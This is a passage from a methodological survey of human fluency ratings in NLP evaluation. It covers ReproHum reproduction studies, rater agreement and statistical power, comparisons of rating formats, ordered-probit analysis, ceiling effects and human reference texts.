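A direct way to check whether a fluency result is reliable is to collect the ratings again. ReproHum, a project involving labs in several countries, has repeated published evaluations of many kinds. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that only 13% of the papers they considered for the project had sufficiently low barriers to repetition. The labs found major flaws in all six evaluations covered in the first round. In the second round, the coordinators gave each evaluation to two labs and told them not to discuss it with each other.

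The project could repeat only studies for which it had enough information, often from the original researchers. These studies are probably better documented than most, so the repeats may overstate how often results in the field repeat.

#### The DExperts study

DExperts, published in 2021, is a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. Its developers compared it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and with three other steering methods, DAPT, PPLM and GeDi. Mechanical Turk workers saw the beginning of a text and two continuations, one from DExperts and one from one of the other systems. They chose the more fluent continuation or called the two equally fluent.

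Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, repeated the fluency question on all 960 pairs. They divided the pairs into 32 batches of 30 and had three people rate each batch, 96 people in all. They recruited on Prolific, another site for paid online tasks, because the project's rules required it. The original paper showed its fluency results only as bar charts and did not report rater agreement or the number of raters. The ReproHum coordinators also did not pass on the original workers' individual answers, although these are public.

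The table shows how often raters preferred DExperts to each competing system. The last column gives the coefficient of variation that ReproHum uses to compare scores. For two studies, it is almost exactly the difference between their scores as a percentage of the average score.

| Rival | Preferred DExperts, original | Preferred DExperts, repeat | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30% | 39% | 26 |
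| DAPT | 26% | 42% | 47 |
| PPLM | 37% | 47% | 24 |
| GeDi | 36% | 45% | 22 |

Dinkar and colleagues reported variation figures of 0.09 for PPLM and 0.08 for GeDi. These must be mistakes, because their own percentages give 24 and 22.

DExperts gained between 9 and 16 points against every rival, but the new raters also chose "equally fluent" less often, which left more votes to be split between the systems. A change in how willing raters are to call a tie can move all the scores even if their view of the systems stays the same, so the gain does not mean that the new raters thought better of DExperts.

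Dinkar and colleagues concluded that they had not reproduced the original results, partly because the rank correlation between the two studies' results, 0.8, was not statistically significant. This test is too weak to settle much because it compares only four rival systems, and even a perfect match between two orderings of four would happen by chance one time in 24. The two studies ranked the systems in the same order except that GPT-2 and DAPT changed places. The larger shift in the DAPT comparison and the low agreement between raters are better evidence of a problem.

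Alpha averaged 0.13 over the 32 batches, close to chance, and ranged from −0.08 to 0.35. Dinkar and colleagues ran three further experiments on the two worst and two best batches.

They first recruited 17 more people per batch, for a total of 20. They also reran the four batches with a new definition of fluency.

| Batch | Alpha, 3 raters | Alpha, 20 raters | Alpha, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
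| 13 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 21 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With 20 raters, agreement fell in the best batches and rose in the worst, leaving all four between 0.12 and 0.23. The earlier extremes came mostly from chance in who rated which batch. Mean agreement hardly changed, because adding raters makes the agreement figure and the average rating steadier but does not make the raters agree more.

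The extra raters also changed the result of every comparison between systems, and DAPT went from less fluent to more fluent. Some of the change may come from the choice of pairs rather than the number of raters, because the 20-rater results cover only 120 of the 960 pairs, or about 30 per rival if the rivals were evenly spread.

For the second experiment, Dinkar and colleagues invited the original 12 raters of these batches to repeat the task about a month later. Seven did, and their alpha with their own earlier answers was 0.46. They agreed with themselves more than with each other, so some of the disagreement between them was a lasting difference of opinion. If that were the only cause, they would have agreed with themselves almost perfectly. Instead they changed many of their answers, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement came from guesswork on close pairs.

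The third experiment concerned the instructions. The original workers had learned that a sentence is fluent if it is grammatically correct and coherent, and had seen worked examples, one of which was hard to follow. In it, a man called Miller is stopped for speeding, and the text breaks off at "reportedly told". In one continuation he threatens a motorist at a red light, and in the other he tells officers that he has been a Star Wars fan for ten years. The instructions listed the Star Wars version as more fluent because it was coherent, though the other stays closer to the subject of traffic offences and neither makes complete sense.

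Dinkar and colleagues replaced the definition with one about grammar, repetition and "word salad", and dropped the confusing examples. Agreement did not consistently improve (see the last column of the table). They suspect that the new definition, which comes from a 2013 paper, suits the systems of that time better than later ones. When a system seldom produces gibberish, a definition focused on gibberish gives raters little to mark down.

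A second lab repeated the same evaluation with 90 raters. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, put the variation across the original and both repeats at 22. They count variation up to about 10 as good, from about 10 to about 30 as medium, and above that as poor.

#### The scientific definitions study

In a 2022 paper on generating scientific definitions, August, Reinecke and Smith had two people, an author of the paper and a research assistant, rate the fluency of 300 definitions from 1 to 4. Three systems had each written 100 of the definitions. One of the systems, DExperts, performed poorly on this task. Its definition of distributed computing began "An Internet-driven by-computing that portion of different computers".

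In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) gave the same 300 definitions to a doctoral student in language technology and a linguistics researcher, neither of whom worked on the paper.

| System | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM-Reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The systems ranked in the same order both times, and the best system's lead over each of the others was statistically significant both times. But every average fell by at least half a point on a scale with only three points between top and bottom. The original team had described its best system's definitions as close to "Very" fluent, and Li and colleagues could not confirm that.

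Alpha fell from 0.63 in the original study to 0.45 in the repeat by Li and colleagues. The original raters received training that the paper does not describe, so Li and colleagues did not train theirs. Li and colleagues also had no copy of the original fluency instructions and had to write new examples. One of their raters found fluency very ambiguous and based their ratings partly on whether a definition was true. The original raters answered a separate question about truth, so they had less reason to mix the two. Both new raters also mentioned stray punctuation and symbols in definitions that they would otherwise have called very fluent, and nobody knows whether the original raters ignored these.

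This study's results repeated better than those of the DExperts study, even though it had only two raters, probably because its systems were much further apart. In the repeat, each system scored about 0.6 points higher than the next. Two raters who differ in strictness can still agree that a system writing full sentences is more fluent than one writing fragments.

#### A style transfer study

ReproHum also repeated the meaning preservation ratings, but not the fluency ratings, from a style transfer evaluation. Reif and colleagues (2022) had used large language models to make sentences more positive. Six professional raters scored the outputs for style, meaning and fluency on sliders from 0 to 100, with three raters per output. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated the meaning ratings with six people recruited on Prolific. The 2022 paper showed its scores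 only in a bar chart, so they recovered the original numbers by measuring the height of the bars in pixels.

All six sets of rewrites scored lower when the study was repeated, and the average fell from 84 to 63. The human-written rewrites fell least, from 85 to 75, and moved from roughly level with the machine-written ones to first place. A system that only paraphrased the sentence fell from first place, at 90, to last, at 46. Alpha was 0.10.

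The original raters began with a calibration session in which they scored ten examples and asked questions, but the Prolific raters had no such session. Onderková and colleagues think this may explain much of the difference. Raters judging whether a gloomy sentence keeps its meaning when it is rewritten as a cheerful one need to know how much of the gloom counts as meaning. Onderková and colleagues also suggest that people have come to expect more of AI since 2021, when the original raters did their work. Neither explanation easily accounts for the sharp drop in the paraphrases' ratings, since the paraphrases had no particular reason to lose more meaning than the other outputs.

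As a check, Belz and colleagues gave the same task to several language models. Across the six systems, the models' scores correlated more strongly with the original scores (0.70) than with the repeat's (0.33). But their overall level was much closer to the repeat's, and, as in the repeat, the human rewrites scored highest. Belz and colleagues concluded that the ratings from both groups of people may be inaccurate.

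The two repeats don't support comparing average scores between papers. Raters gave the same definitions an average of 3.71 in one study and 3.02 in the other, even though the second team had tried to copy the first team's instructions. A system that scores 4.3 for fluency in one paper may well be worse than a system that scores 4.0 in another. Comparisons within one study are safer, as long as the systems differ enough.

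### Small and large groups of raters

Belz and colleagues compiled the results of 26 sets of repeats from 2023 to 2025. Each set covers one criterion in one published evaluation, and only three concern fluency. One of these, with three raters and a three-point scale, had a variation of 10, which is good. The variation was 22 for the DExperts study and 27 for the scientific definitions study.

Results from studies with more raters tended to repeat better. Belz and colleagues counted 14 cases with at least seven raters, and the variation was below 23 in 13 of them. Eleven sets had at most six raters in the original study and every repeat. Eight of these had a variation above 25. The other three did well, but they are all criteria from a single paper.

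Evaluations with more raters tended to repeat better, but the studies also differed in many other ways. Those with large groups more often used pairwise comparison, which also seems to repeat better than scoring, and some criteria are easier to judge than others. A large group doesn't guarantee a close repeat, since a grammaticality comparison with more than 200 raters in both the original study and the repeat had a variation of 22, the same as the DExperts study. Still, small groups were a risk in every kind of evaluation.

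A study's total number of raters can be much larger than the number who rate each text. Dinkar and colleagues had 96 raters, but only three saw any given pair.

### What three marks per sentence can show

In both reviews of older papers, studies most often collect three ratings per sentence. Roughly estimating what this design can detect requires knowing how widely ratings vary on a five-point scale and how much raters agree. When Karpinska and colleagues had crowd workers rate the grammar of short human-written stories, the standard deviation was about 0.9 and alpha, which measures agreement, was about 0.2.

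The variance is the square of the standard deviation, here 0.81. Alpha is roughly the share of that variance due to real differences between the texts, so about 0.16 comes from the texts and the other 0.65 from the raters.

For a single sentence, averaging three ratings divides the raters' part of the variance by three, from 0.65 to 0.22. The square root of 0.22, about 0.46, is the typical error in the average. The sentence's true score, meaning the average that a very large group would give it, will usually be within about twice that error. A sentence that three people rate at 3.7 on average could therefore have a true score anywhere from 2.8 to 4.6. Researchers who train or test automatic fluency measures on individual sentences often use scores like this.

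An average over many sentences is steadier. Suppose two systems each write 100 sentences, and three people rate each one. The variance of each system's average is (0.16 + 0.22) ÷ 100, or 0.0038. The difference between the two averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is the square root of 0.0076, about 0.087. A lead is usually considered statistically significant only if it is about twice this error, or 0.17.

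| Sentences per system | Marks per sentence | Marks per system | Uncertainty in one sentence's score | Smallest lead that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±0.9 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±0.4 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | ±0.9 | 0.10 |

If one system is truly 0.1 points more fluent than the other, a study with 100 sentences and three marks each will detect this only about one time in five. Otherwise, the study will find no significant difference, and the next study may well reverse any ranking published from it. If the true lead is 0.25 points, the chance of detecting it is about four in five.

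Many published leads are too small for such a study to detect. The average fluency scores of Mukherjee and colleagues' six systems spanned only 0.32 points, so neighbouring systems typically differed by about 0.06. Ratings near the top of a scale vary less, but even if they varied only half as much, a study with 100 sentences and three ratings each could detect only leads of about 0.09 or more.

The table also shows that adding sentences can be a better use of money than adding marks. A study with 300 sentences and three marks each can detect smaller leads than one with 100 sentences and 20 marks each, with less than half as many marks. The extra marks per sentence are worthwhile for someone who needs a reliable score for each sentence.

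All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is roughly true when many people each mark a few sentences but not when the same three people mark everything. Each of the three may consistently prefer one system's style, and adding more sentences only measures those preferences more precisely. Average scores can also differ between groups of raters by as much as the differences between systems that researchers hope to detect. Karpinska and colleagues had equally qualified groups of workers mark the same 200 stories on three different days, and the average grammar scores were 4.00, 3.86 and 3.98.

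In the 2019 study, which had this design, the baseline's lead over StyleEQ on transferred sentences averaged 0.25 points across the three scholars. If they are a random sample of literary scholars, the usual small-sample formula gives a range of about 0.01 to 0.49 for the average lead among all such scholars. Ten scholars whose preferences varied by the same amount would have narrowed that range to about 0.18 to 0.32.

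## Experiments on the rating scale

Using more raters and sentences makes an average steadier but costs money, and changing the way people answer may be cheaper. Instead of asking for a score from 1 to 5, a researcher can ask raters to place a sentence on a sliding line or choose the better of two sentences. Several teams have tested such changes by having people judge the same texts with different rating formats. Most asked about clarity or coherence, either alongside fluency or instead of it, so some of their results are more relevant to fluency than others.

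### Scoring a text or comparing it with another

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments. In each pair, one group of raters scored texts one at a time, while another group saw two texts side by side and moved a slider toward the better one, further for a stronger preference. The texts were Wikipedia introductions in which computer systems had chosen how to refer to each person, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short picture descriptions such as "the small blue fan".

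Raters judged both clarity and fluency each time. For clarity, comparing gave better results in all three pairs. The fluency results, shown in the table, are mixed. Agreement is measured by Kendall's W, where 1 means that all raters ranked the texts in the same order and 0 means no agreement. The last two columns, calculated from the statistics that Belz and Kow report, give the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between systems.

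| Texts | Pairs of systems told apart, scoring | Same, comparing | Agreement, scoring | Agreement, comparing | Share due to systems, scoring | Share due to systems, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 53% | 45% |
| Forecasts | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 34% | 18% |
| Pictures | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 12% | 9% |

The comparison experiments distinguished more systems than the scoring experiments for the forecasts and pictures, but they had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many trials, which makes any real difference easier to detect. The share due to systems does not grow just because there are more trials, and it was lower for comparisons in all three pairs. That measure slightly disadvantages comparisons, because a text's score also depends on which text it was compared with. Even so, these experiments provide little evidence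 that comparing texts in itself improves fluency judgements.

The two Wikipedia experiments are the cleanest test, since each had 300 trials and ten linguistics students from the same universities. On clarity, raters told apart 26 of 45 pairs of systems when they compared texts, up from 19 when they scored them, and agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.72. Belz and Kow think the raters found clarity harder than fluency to score on a numbered scale. If so, comparing helps most when people don't know how to score a criterion.

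Comparing descriptions also reduces the effect of differences in raters' strictness. When people scored the picture descriptions on an unmarked slider, differences between raters accounted for as much of the variation in fluency scores as differences between systems did. The differences between raters mostly disappeared when people compared two descriptions, because a strict rater is equally strict with both.

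Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that the better format depends on how many faults the texts have. They used five summaries of each of 100 news stories, four by different systems and one by a human. Sixty raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7, and another 60 ranked the five summaries of a story from best to worst. Three raters judged each summary in each task.

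| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha, scoring | Krippendorff's alpha, ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Ranking nearly doubled agreement on coherence but lowered it on repetition. Most repetition scores were 7, meaning the summary did not repeat itself at all. Ties were not allowed, so the rankers had to order these summaries anyway, and some complained that this was difficult. The order they gave these summaries was probably close to arbitrary.

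Steen and Markert did not test fluency because their early trials suggested that recent summarizers were too fluent to tell apart. Rating the fluency of modern systems therefore seems more like rating repetition than rating coherence, and forcing people to rank flawless texts is likely to produce noise.

### Numbered points or a continuous line

A sliding line lets a rater give a score between two whole numbers, such as slightly above 4. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared a list of seven labeled points with an unmarked line, where the computer converted the rater's chosen position to a score from 0 to 100. In each experiment with the weather forecasts, 22 university staff rated the texts. Eight linguistics students rated the picture descriptions.

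The two formats gave very similar average fluency scores. For the picture descriptions, the systems' averages on the line and on the seven-point scale had a correlation of 0.95. When the same eight students repeated the line experiment, the new averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the earlier ones, so changing the scale affected the results about as much as repeating the test. For the forecasts, the correlation between the two formats was also 0.95, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.71, so some systems with similar scores changed places.

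Ratings on the line distinguished slightly more pairs of systems on fluency than ratings on the point scale, 15 against 14 for the pictures and 26 against 23 for the forecasts. Raters agreed more on the line for the pictures (0.68 against 0.64) but less for the forecasts (0.48 against 0.53). These differences are too small and inconsistent to favour either format. However, raters strongly preferred the line, which let them avoid choosing between two points when neither fitted.

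Survey researchers have found much the same in other fields. Funke and Reips randomly assigned participants in a web survey to five-point scales or sliders with 250 steps. People with sliders adjusted their answers more often, but the averages did not differ. Preston and Colman (2000) cite several studies in which the number of points made little difference to reliability. They also cite a simulation in which agreement between raters rose as the scale went from two points to seven, then hardly changed even with 100. Moving from three points to seven may therefore help, but the extra points alone are unlikely to add much when moving from seven to 100.

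### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

A continuous scale makes some calculations easier. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) tested one in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, with fluency as the only criterion. Mechanical Turk workers read machine translations and said how far they agreed that the text was fluent, on either a five-point scale or a slider from 0 to 100.

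Each batch of 100 sentences contained 70 ordinary translations and 30 checks. Ten of the checks were exact repeats of sentences the worker had already scored, and ten were damaged copies with two random words repeated in the wrong places. A careful worker should score a repeat nearly the same as before and a damaged copy clearly lower. The team kept only the workers for whom this difference was statistically significant.

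They also standardised the scores, which means converting each one to its distance from that rater's own average:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

Suppose one rater averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20. An 80 from the first and a 60 from the second both standardize to +1, because each is one standard deviation above that rater's average.

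To compare the formats, Graham and colleagues sorted the slider scores into five categories and calculated kappa. They did not report a standardised figure for workers' agreement with themselves, because standardising is only meant to remove differences between workers.

| Format | Kappa, same worker twice | Kappa, two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Five points, all workers | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Five points, workers who passed | 0.52 | 0.08 |
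| Slider, all workers | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Slider, workers who passed | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Slider, workers who passed, standardised | not reported | 0.17 |

The slider on its own did slightly worse than the five-point scale. Removing careless workers made each person's slider scores much more consistent, and standardising the scores then improved agreement between people, but only to about the level the five-point scale had reached without either step. The improvement is larger if the scores are sorted into only two categories, good and bad, where kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.48, but the team had no five-point result to compare with this.

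Only 13% of workers passed the filter, including 10% of those judging English and none of those judging German. The team thought many of those who failed had been working in good faith.

Standardising can change how systems rank. In a small trial with eleven systems and an average of 55 translations each, one system ranked second on the workers' raw slider scores and sixth after standardising. Its raw lead over the next three systems was less than two points out of 100, so neither ranking is reliable. Standardising is fair only if every rater sees a similar mix of good and bad sentences. If one rater gets the best system's output, subtracting that rater's high average removes some of the system's real advantage along with the rater's leniency.

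A larger follow-up the same year, *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency* by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, collected 91,100 fluency judgements from 536 workers, using eight versions of the task. Some workers saw a slider with no marks, and others saw their exact score as they moved it. One version asked whether the text was fluent English, another whether the person who wrote it was fluent in English, and another whether the text was clearly written. The team did not report agreement separately for each version, so the results don't show how much the wording matters. Of the workers, 49% passed a simpler version of the check, and the fastest batch of 100 translations took 22 seconds.

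### Scoring against a fixed number

In another format, raters see a human-written text with a number attached and score other texts in proportion. If the human text has a score of 100, a text that seems half as good gets 50. In 2018, Novikova and colleagues developed a version called RankME for systems that help users complete a task. Raters score several outputs together against the same reference, so they compare the outputs and also indicate how much they differ.

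Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four ways of judging replies in open-ended chat. Three systems each replied to 50 Reddit conversations, and 40 Mechanical Turk workers per format judged the replies for readability and coherence. One group used a scale from 1 to 6. A second, as in RankME, could give any score from 0 to 999 relative to a human reply worth 100. A third did the same, except that an automatic formula set the human reply's score. A fourth ranked the replies.

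The table gives two versions of a reliability measure for readability, where 1 means perfect reliability. Consistency ignores differences in how strict workers are overall, while agreement counts those differences as error.

| Format | Consistency | Agreement | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.59 | 33 |
| Human reply worth 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 43 |
| Human reply worth a calculated number | 0.83 | 0.83 | 43 |
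| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 33 |

On the six-point scale, reliability drops from 0.75 to 0.59 when differences in raters' strictness are taken into account. Ranking has no such drop, because every ranker assigns the same set of ranks, but it is no more consistent than the six-point scale.

There are reasons to doubt the high figure of 0.95 for the fixed number. Santhanam and Shaikh note that it was the only figure that did not reach the significance threshold. Workers who used the fixed number also gave readability and coherence very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two, compared with 0.10 on the six-point scale. They suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If workers all start from 100 and adjust it according to a general impression of the reply, they will agree with each other very well, but their scores may be a poor measure of readability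 in particular.

### Labels, midpoints and zeros

A rating scale can be hard to use when its labels describe different things. Graham and colleagues list fluency labels that translation researchers have used: "Flawless English", "Good English", "Non-native English", "Disfluent English" and "Incomprehensible". "Non-native" describes a likely writer, while "Incomprehensible" describes the effect on a reader. A sentence like "I am agree with this plan" is clearly non-native but easy to understand, and a rater could reasonably choose either "Non-native English" or "Disfluent English". Graham and colleagues avoided this problem by asking raters how far they agreed with a statement, using a slider labeled only at its two ends. They also cite medical research in which the exact wording of the labels strongly affected patients' ratings of their own health.

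Labels also affect the size of each step. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (2024) describes a scale on which the linguist Sharoff deliberately made the last gap larger. He scored the labels "none or hardly at all", "slightly", "somewhat or partly" and "strongly or very much so" as 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. This is more accurate than treating the steps as equal, provided that the raters see the same gap as the researcher.

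An odd number of points gives raters a middle option. On an agree-or-disagree scale, the middle suits people who can't decide. On a five-point scale from "not fluent" to "perfectly fluent", a 3 means that the rater judges the sentence mediocre, but undecided raters may choose it too. Survey designers disagree about whether to offer a midpoint. Effortmark's *Spotlight H*, a guide to survey scales, notes that removing it forces reluctant people to commit, but that people who wanted the middle for any other reason will pick one of the two central points at random. On a six-point scale, these raters give a 3 or a 4 by chance. Over many raters, such marks still average 3.5, the middle of the scale, so the main drawback is extra noise of about half a point per mark.

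Starting a scale at 0 instead of 1 does not change the ranking of systems if raters treat the points in the same way, but it does change the percentage differences between them. If one system averages 4 and another averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, the first seems 33% better. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same ratings become 3 and 2, and the lead becomes 50%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the bottom of the scale is not a true absence of fluency in the way that zero metres is an absence of length.

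Including a zero on the scale might also change how people answer, if some feel that a 0 is too harsh for a sentence that makes any sense. Researchers seem not to have tested this for fluency. Gero and colleagues used a 0-to-5 scale, which has a zero and an even number of points. If their scholars avoided the zero, they were in practice using a five-point scale.

### Why averaging labels can pick the wrong system

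An average treats the steps between labels as equal, which they may well not be. Suppose the five labels stand for these true amounts of fluency:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

A steady system gets a 3 for every sentence, while an uneven system gets a 2 for half its sentences and a 5 for the other half.

| System | Average label | Average true value |
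|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Uneven | 3.5 | 2.875 |

The uneven system scores higher on the labels but lower in true value. A 5 is two points above a 3 as a label but only 0.75 above it in true value, while a 2 is one point below a 3 on both measures. The usual published average would therefore rank the worse system first.

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proved that average ratings can reverse a rater's real preference even when the steps on the scale are equal, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater always rounds up to the next whole mark. A system whose sentences are all worth exactly 3.0 averages 3.0. A system with half its sentences worth 2.1 and half worth 3.1 has a true average of 2.6, but its marks are 3s and 4s, which average 3.5. Rounding up adds less than one point, so it can only reverse true differences smaller than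 one point, but differences between competing systems are usually that small.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested average ratings on stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Ninety crowd workers rated the stories from 1 to 5. They also read five stories by each of two writers, human or model, and estimated the chance that one writer was better than the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results: each model would beat the next smaller one, people would beat the smallest model, and people would be level with the largest. The direct estimates matched all five, but the average ratings matched only two.

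Although this seems like a serious failure of averaging, the four models' ratings were in the expected order. The two larger models led the next one down by 0.32 and 0.24 points, but neither lead was statistically significant. Unexpectedly, the human stories were rated 0.39 points below those of the largest model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider this probably wrong, because people in earlier research couldn't tell the two apart. But people can prefer one author's stories without being able to identify the author. The raters were also judging the quality of the stories, which involves much more than fluency.

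Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which avoid rounding. They also point out that averaging ratings across people assumes they all agree on the best and worst possible texts. Standardising does not fully solve this, and Belz and Kow's picture experiment shows how differently people can use an unmarked line.

### The ordered-probit model

Statisticians can use the ordered-probit model to analyse ordered labels without assuming equal steps between them. In this model, each sentence has a hidden fluency value on a continuous line, and raters report only which section of the line it falls in. Five labels need four boundaries between sections, which can be any distance apart.

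Suppose raters give an older system a 1 for 5% of its sentences, a 2 for 15%, a 3 for 30%, a 4 for 30% and a 5 for 20%. Under the model, the hidden values follow a bell curve, and for this system we can set the curve's centre at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. The boundary between 1 and 2 must then be at −1.64, because 5% of the curve lies below that point. The boundary between 2 and 3 must have 20% below it, which puts it at −0.84, and the other two are at 0 and 0.84. The section for 2 is slightly narrower than those for 3 and 4 because the spacing depends on the ratings.

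A newer system uses the same boundaries, because the same people are marking on the same scale, but its bell curve sits further along the line. If its centre is at m, the chance of a given mark is

P(mark) = Φ(upper boundary − m) − Φ(lower boundary − m)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With m = 0.5, the chance of a 5 is 1 − Φ(0.84 − 0.5), or about 37%, compared with 20% for the older system. In a real analysis the researcher knows the marks but not the boundaries or m, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed marks most likely. The estimate of m is the difference in fluency between the two systems.

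The model can also include a term for each rater, which moves all of a strict rater's marks down, and one for each source text, since some texts are harder than others. These terms matter whichever scale a study uses. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which every system was equally good and found that common significance tests, which treat every mark as independent, produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should have.

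Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured how much the ordered-probit model helps. They fitted it to existing human ratings and used the results to simulate experiments with known differences between two systems, running 100 for each combination of size, noise and difference. They analysed each experiment with both the ordered-probit model and a standard model that treats the ratings as ordinary numbers.

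The ordered-probit model was always more likely to find the difference, especially when the difference was small and the ratings were noisy. With 50 texts it did about as well as the standard model with 100, which would be a large saving for researchers who pay by the rating. But the data were generated by the ordered-probit model, so the simulation shows what happens if that model describes raters correctly and can't show that it does. The main simulations also used six-point ratings of qualities such as naturalness and informativeness. Howcroft and Rieser used their one set of fluency ratings, on a five-point scale, only in extra simulations.

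The basic model moves a bell curve along the line but gives every system the same spread, so it can't describe both a steady system that always gets a 3 and an uneven one that gets only 2s and 5s. An analyst would have to let the spreads differ as well. Even then, the result depends on assuming that the hidden values follow a bell curve.

### When plain averages are good enough

Averages are easy to calculate, and readers can understand them without knowing any statistics. They also usually give the same ranking as more careful methods. In the tests by Belz and Kow, system averages from seven points and from a continuous line were nearly interchangeable, and Steen and Markert found that scoring and ranking gave compatible orders of systems for both criteria. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, a study based on simulations and on existing rating data,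 reports that averages can keep items in the right order but distort the distances between them. (Cumulative link models are the family that includes ordered probit.)

Two systems can sometimes be ranked by average rating without knowing the true values the labels stand for. If one system's shares of marks of at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5 all match or exceed the other's, its average will be at least as high, as long as a higher label never means a worse sentence.

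| System | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Uneven | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The steady system is ahead at the "at least 3" threshold and the uneven one is ahead at the next two, so the winner depends on how bad a 2 is. A statistical model alone can't settle that, because a publisher of safety instructions may care more about bad sentences than a writer of advertising slogans does. Readers could run this check themselves if a study published the full counts of marks as well as the averages.

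Even when average ratings rank systems reliably, they are not enough in two cases. One is a claim about the size of a difference, such as that a system has closed half the gap to human writing. The other is a small lead in a small study, where the ordered-probit model may detect a difference that an ordinary test misses.

### The top of the scale

The distances are most distorted when nearly all the marks are high. The example from the ordered-probit model shows how this happens. The table gives the marks that raters would award as the newer system's curve moves along the hidden line in equal steps of 0.5.

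| Hidden fluency compared with the older system | Average mark | Share of 5s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.45 | 20% |
| +0.5 | 3.95 | 37% |
| +1.0 | 4.37 | 56% |
| +1.5 | 4.67 | 74% |
| +2.0 | 4.85 | 88% |
| +2.5 | 4.94 | 95% |

The first improvement raises the average rating by half a point and the last by less than a tenth, although the systems improved by the same amount each time. Because of this ceiling effect, a researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

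Published scores have already reached this part of the scale. Mukherjee and colleagues' six style transfer systems all averaged at least 4.6, and the best and worst differed by only 8% of the range from 1 to 5. If their raters used the boundaries in the example, the hidden difference would be about 1.0, as large as the one between average scores of 3.45 and 4.37. This is only an illustration, because the real boundaries are unknown. Language models have improved a great deal since then. Human fluency scores for the newest models are hard to find, but there is little reason to think that people would use more of the scale for the models of 2025 and 2026.

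A finer scale does not recover the lost differences if raters see nothing wrong with the sentences. A more demanding top label may help a little. On the continuous line that Belz and Kow used for weather forecasts, the best end was labelled "statement couldn't be read better", which leaves more room above a merely correct sentence than "fluent" does. Choosing harder source texts would help more, because systems then make mistakes that raters can notice.

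Better analysis can't do much about a ceiling either. In a study with 100 sentences and three marks each, the two best systems in the table would get about 37 and 15 marks below 5, out of 300. The difference between them depends on those few marks, and one rater who never gives a 5 could outweigh it. Reporting the two counts would be more useful than reporting averages of 4.85 and 4.94, since most readers can understand the difference between falling short of 5 on one mark in eight and on one in 20.

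## Experiments on adding human-written reference sentences

An average fluency score of 4.85 is easier to interpret if the same raters have also scored human-written sentences. If they gave the human sentences 4.9, the system writes almost as well as people. If they gave them 4.6, either the system writes better than those people did or the raters were scoring something other than quality.

Reference sentences can serve four purposes in a rating task. They can set an upper bound for the scores, assuming that no system writes better than a competent person. They can help calibrate raters by giving them a shared idea of what deserves a high mark. They can help identify inattentive raters, since someone who gives a published novelist's sentence a 1 and a garbled output a 5 is probably not reading. Researchers can also mix them unlabeled with the outputs, then score and rank them as if they came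 from another system.

One reference sentence can't always serve all four purposes, because a sentence hidden among the machine-generated ones has to look like every other item, while one used as a fixed point on the scale works best when raters know what it is. Santhanam and Shaikh told their raters that a human reply was worth 100, and the raters may have anchored on that number.

### GPT-2 against human storytellers

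Most of the papers that Karpinska and colleagues reviewed had crowd workers rate machine-written text without human writing for comparison, so the team tested what raters can detect with that design. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write short stories based on a given idea, such as "There are 10 legendary dentists who review every toothpaste." Each prompt had a story by a forum member and one by GPT-2, which the team had trained further on stories from the forum. They cut all stories to at most 150 words.

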